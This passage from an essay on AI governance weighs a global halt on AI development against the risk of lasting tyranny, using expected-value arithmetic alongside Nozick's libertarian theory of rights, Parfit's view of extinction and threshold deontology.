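On Belrose's figures, where the limit was 0.057, a halt would be slightly better than no halt if the tyranny it risked had a 1% chance of falling each century. If that chance were 0.1%, the halt would be worse than no halt even at a 10% risk of extinction. Nobody could tell these two regimes apart in advance, or even after living under one for a hundred years. If life under the regime were worse than no life, t could exceed 1. Caplan thinks an eternity of Orwell's world might be worse than extinction for this reason.

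The table counts people who have not been born, which not everyone would do. In a thought experiment described in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the last 1% could have had descendants for ages. On his view, a tyranny that eventually ends is a small loss next to extinction.

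Someone who counts only people alive today would get a different answer. If those people have 40 years left on average, extinction takes all 40, and a 40-year tyranny that halves the value of life takes the equivalent of 20, so t is 0.5. A ten-year tyranny would still have a t of about 0.13, compared with 0.00005 under the assumptions in the table. People who care mainly about the present should therefore worry much more about a halt that leads to a decade or two of tyranny.

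### If rights cannot be added up

This arithmetic assumes that governments may trade freedom for lives, and many defenders of a right to compute would object to that. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state, describes a boundary around each person that others may not cross without consent. Nozick then considers why anyone should forbid such crossings rather than allow them as long as the offender pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off.

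One of Nozick's reasons is that offenders may not be caught. If a is the chance of catching them, K is everything they would then have to pay, and G is their gain, they still gain on average from crossing the boundary when aK < (1 − a)G. For a company whose AI killed everyone, a would be zero, which is the gap in Buterin's liability rules. His reasoning therefore gives people grounds to forbid a training run in advance if it would probably kill them.

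Most dangerous acts carry only a risk of harm, and for these Nozick proposes a principle of compensation. His example is a person with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. Driving is an ordinary and important part of life, so the people who gain safety from the ban must make up for the disadvantage it causes, perhaps by paying for taxis. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

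If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, a company that trains a superintelligence resembles the roulette player. A doctoral student who wants to publish a cheaper training method, or a university that has to hand over its chips, is closer to the epileptic. Paying $200,000 a year to each of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would cost $14 billion a year, or less than $2 for each person the halt protects. But money would not replace the freedom to publish, and it is hard to see what would compensate a country for losing its say over its own laws.

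Nozick's account of self-defence allows people to use force against someone who poses a threat, even if that person is not responsible for it. The force must be proportionate to the harm and no greater than needed to repel the threat. Applied to a halt, this would let governments stop developers who mean well, but not search homes if inspecting data centres was enough.

A stricter libertarian might say that any risk to another person violates their rights, but then almost nobody would be free to do anything. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, gives the examples of very mildly toxic pollution and planes flying overhead, and notes that Nozick saw the problem. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the more moderate view that some risks need the consent of the person who bears them and others don't. A chance of several per cent that everyone dies is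 surely not like the risk from a passing plane. But governments that enforced a halt would also impose a risk of tyranny on people who had not agreed to it. If AI companies need everyone's consent, supporters of a halt have to explain why those governments don't.

Some libertarians reject the state altogether. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's case for even a minimal state fails at every step. Anyone who concludes from this that no state has the authority to forbid risky acts is unlikely to accept a worldwide agency that forbids them.

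Other people who take rights seriously think an emergency can override them. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* distinguishes infringing a right, which means crossing someone's boundary without permission, from violating it, which means doing so without a conclusive justification. Lightly striking a person might infringe their rights without violating them if it were the only way to save millions of lives, though the striker would normally still owe an apology or compensation. Threshold deontology is the more general view that rights block ordinary trade-offs but give way past some level of disaster. Nozick himself left open whether they do.

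Applying this view to AI requires deciding what the threshold measures. A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million. Almost every estimate passes any plausible threshold if expected deaths count, but only the most pessimistic estimates pass if the disaster has to be probable before rights give way. Courts usually want good evidence as well as high stakes. A judge would not let the police search every house in a city because of a 2% chance that one of them held a bomb.

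The threshold should also rise with what people are asked to give up. Sealing a company's chips is a fairly light infringement, and strong but disputed evidence might justify it. Justifying reading everyone's requests to AI systems would take much better evidence. A threshold deontologist could consistently support a ceiling on training now and refuse to let officials search people's computers, even if that made the ceiling less effective.

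### What the rule leaves out

The worked cases set c to zero, which favors the halt. About 60 million people die each year. If a ten-year halt held back AI that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 60 million more people would die over the decade, or 0.75% of the people now alive. For someone who counts only people now alive, c would be roughly 0.0075, and the limit in Belrose's case would fall from 0.057 to 0.036. If the AI would have prevented half of all deaths, c would be nearly 0.04. That is more than the entire 2% risk of extinction, so the halt would do more harm than good however mild the tyranny.

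The four probabilities also depend on one another. Stricter enforcement lowers p1 and raises q1, so nobody can assume a halt that removes all the danger and barely threatens liberty. In a hypothetical case, the chance of extinction without a halt is 10% and the chance of tyranny is zero. A mild halt that controls only large data centres cuts the extinction risk to 6% and brings a 2% risk of tyranny. A strict one that reaches home computers cuts the extinction risk to 1% but brings a 25% risk of tyranny. If t is 0.3, both halts are better than none, but the mild one's net benefit is more than twice as large (0.034 against 0.015). The strict halt is better than the mild one only if t is below about 0.22.

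A tyranny would also affect the risk of extinction. The post *Singleton*, like Bostrom, argues that stronger global coordination would reduce most of the large dangers. Caplan gives a reason to doubt that a totalitarian world government would reduce them. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world tyranny might stop AI development very effectively but miss some other disaster, or start its own AI project that no official dared to criticise.

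Uncertainty about t, the badness of lasting tyranny relative to extinction, can also change the decision. Suppose someone is 90% sure that lasting tyranny would be 5% as bad as extinction, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it would be three times as bad. Their average t is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3, or about 0.35. If a halt would prevent a 10% risk of extinction but create a 35% risk of lasting tyranny, they should oppose it, even though they think it is very likely the better choice.

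A halt may also fail after people have given up liberties for it. If it had an even chance of collapsing, and the 10% risk of extinction then returned in full, p1 would be 5% instead of zero. The surveillance powers might survive the collapse, leaving the risk of tyranny at 35%. In that case, the limit on t would fall from 0.29 to 0.14. If the collapse also set off a race with stockpiled chips that raised the risk of extinction to 15%, the limit would be 0.07. At 20%, the halt would not have reduced the risk of extinction at all. But if researchers had used the time well, so that the risk after a collapse was only 4%, the limit would be 0.23, close to the 0.29 for a halt that never failed.
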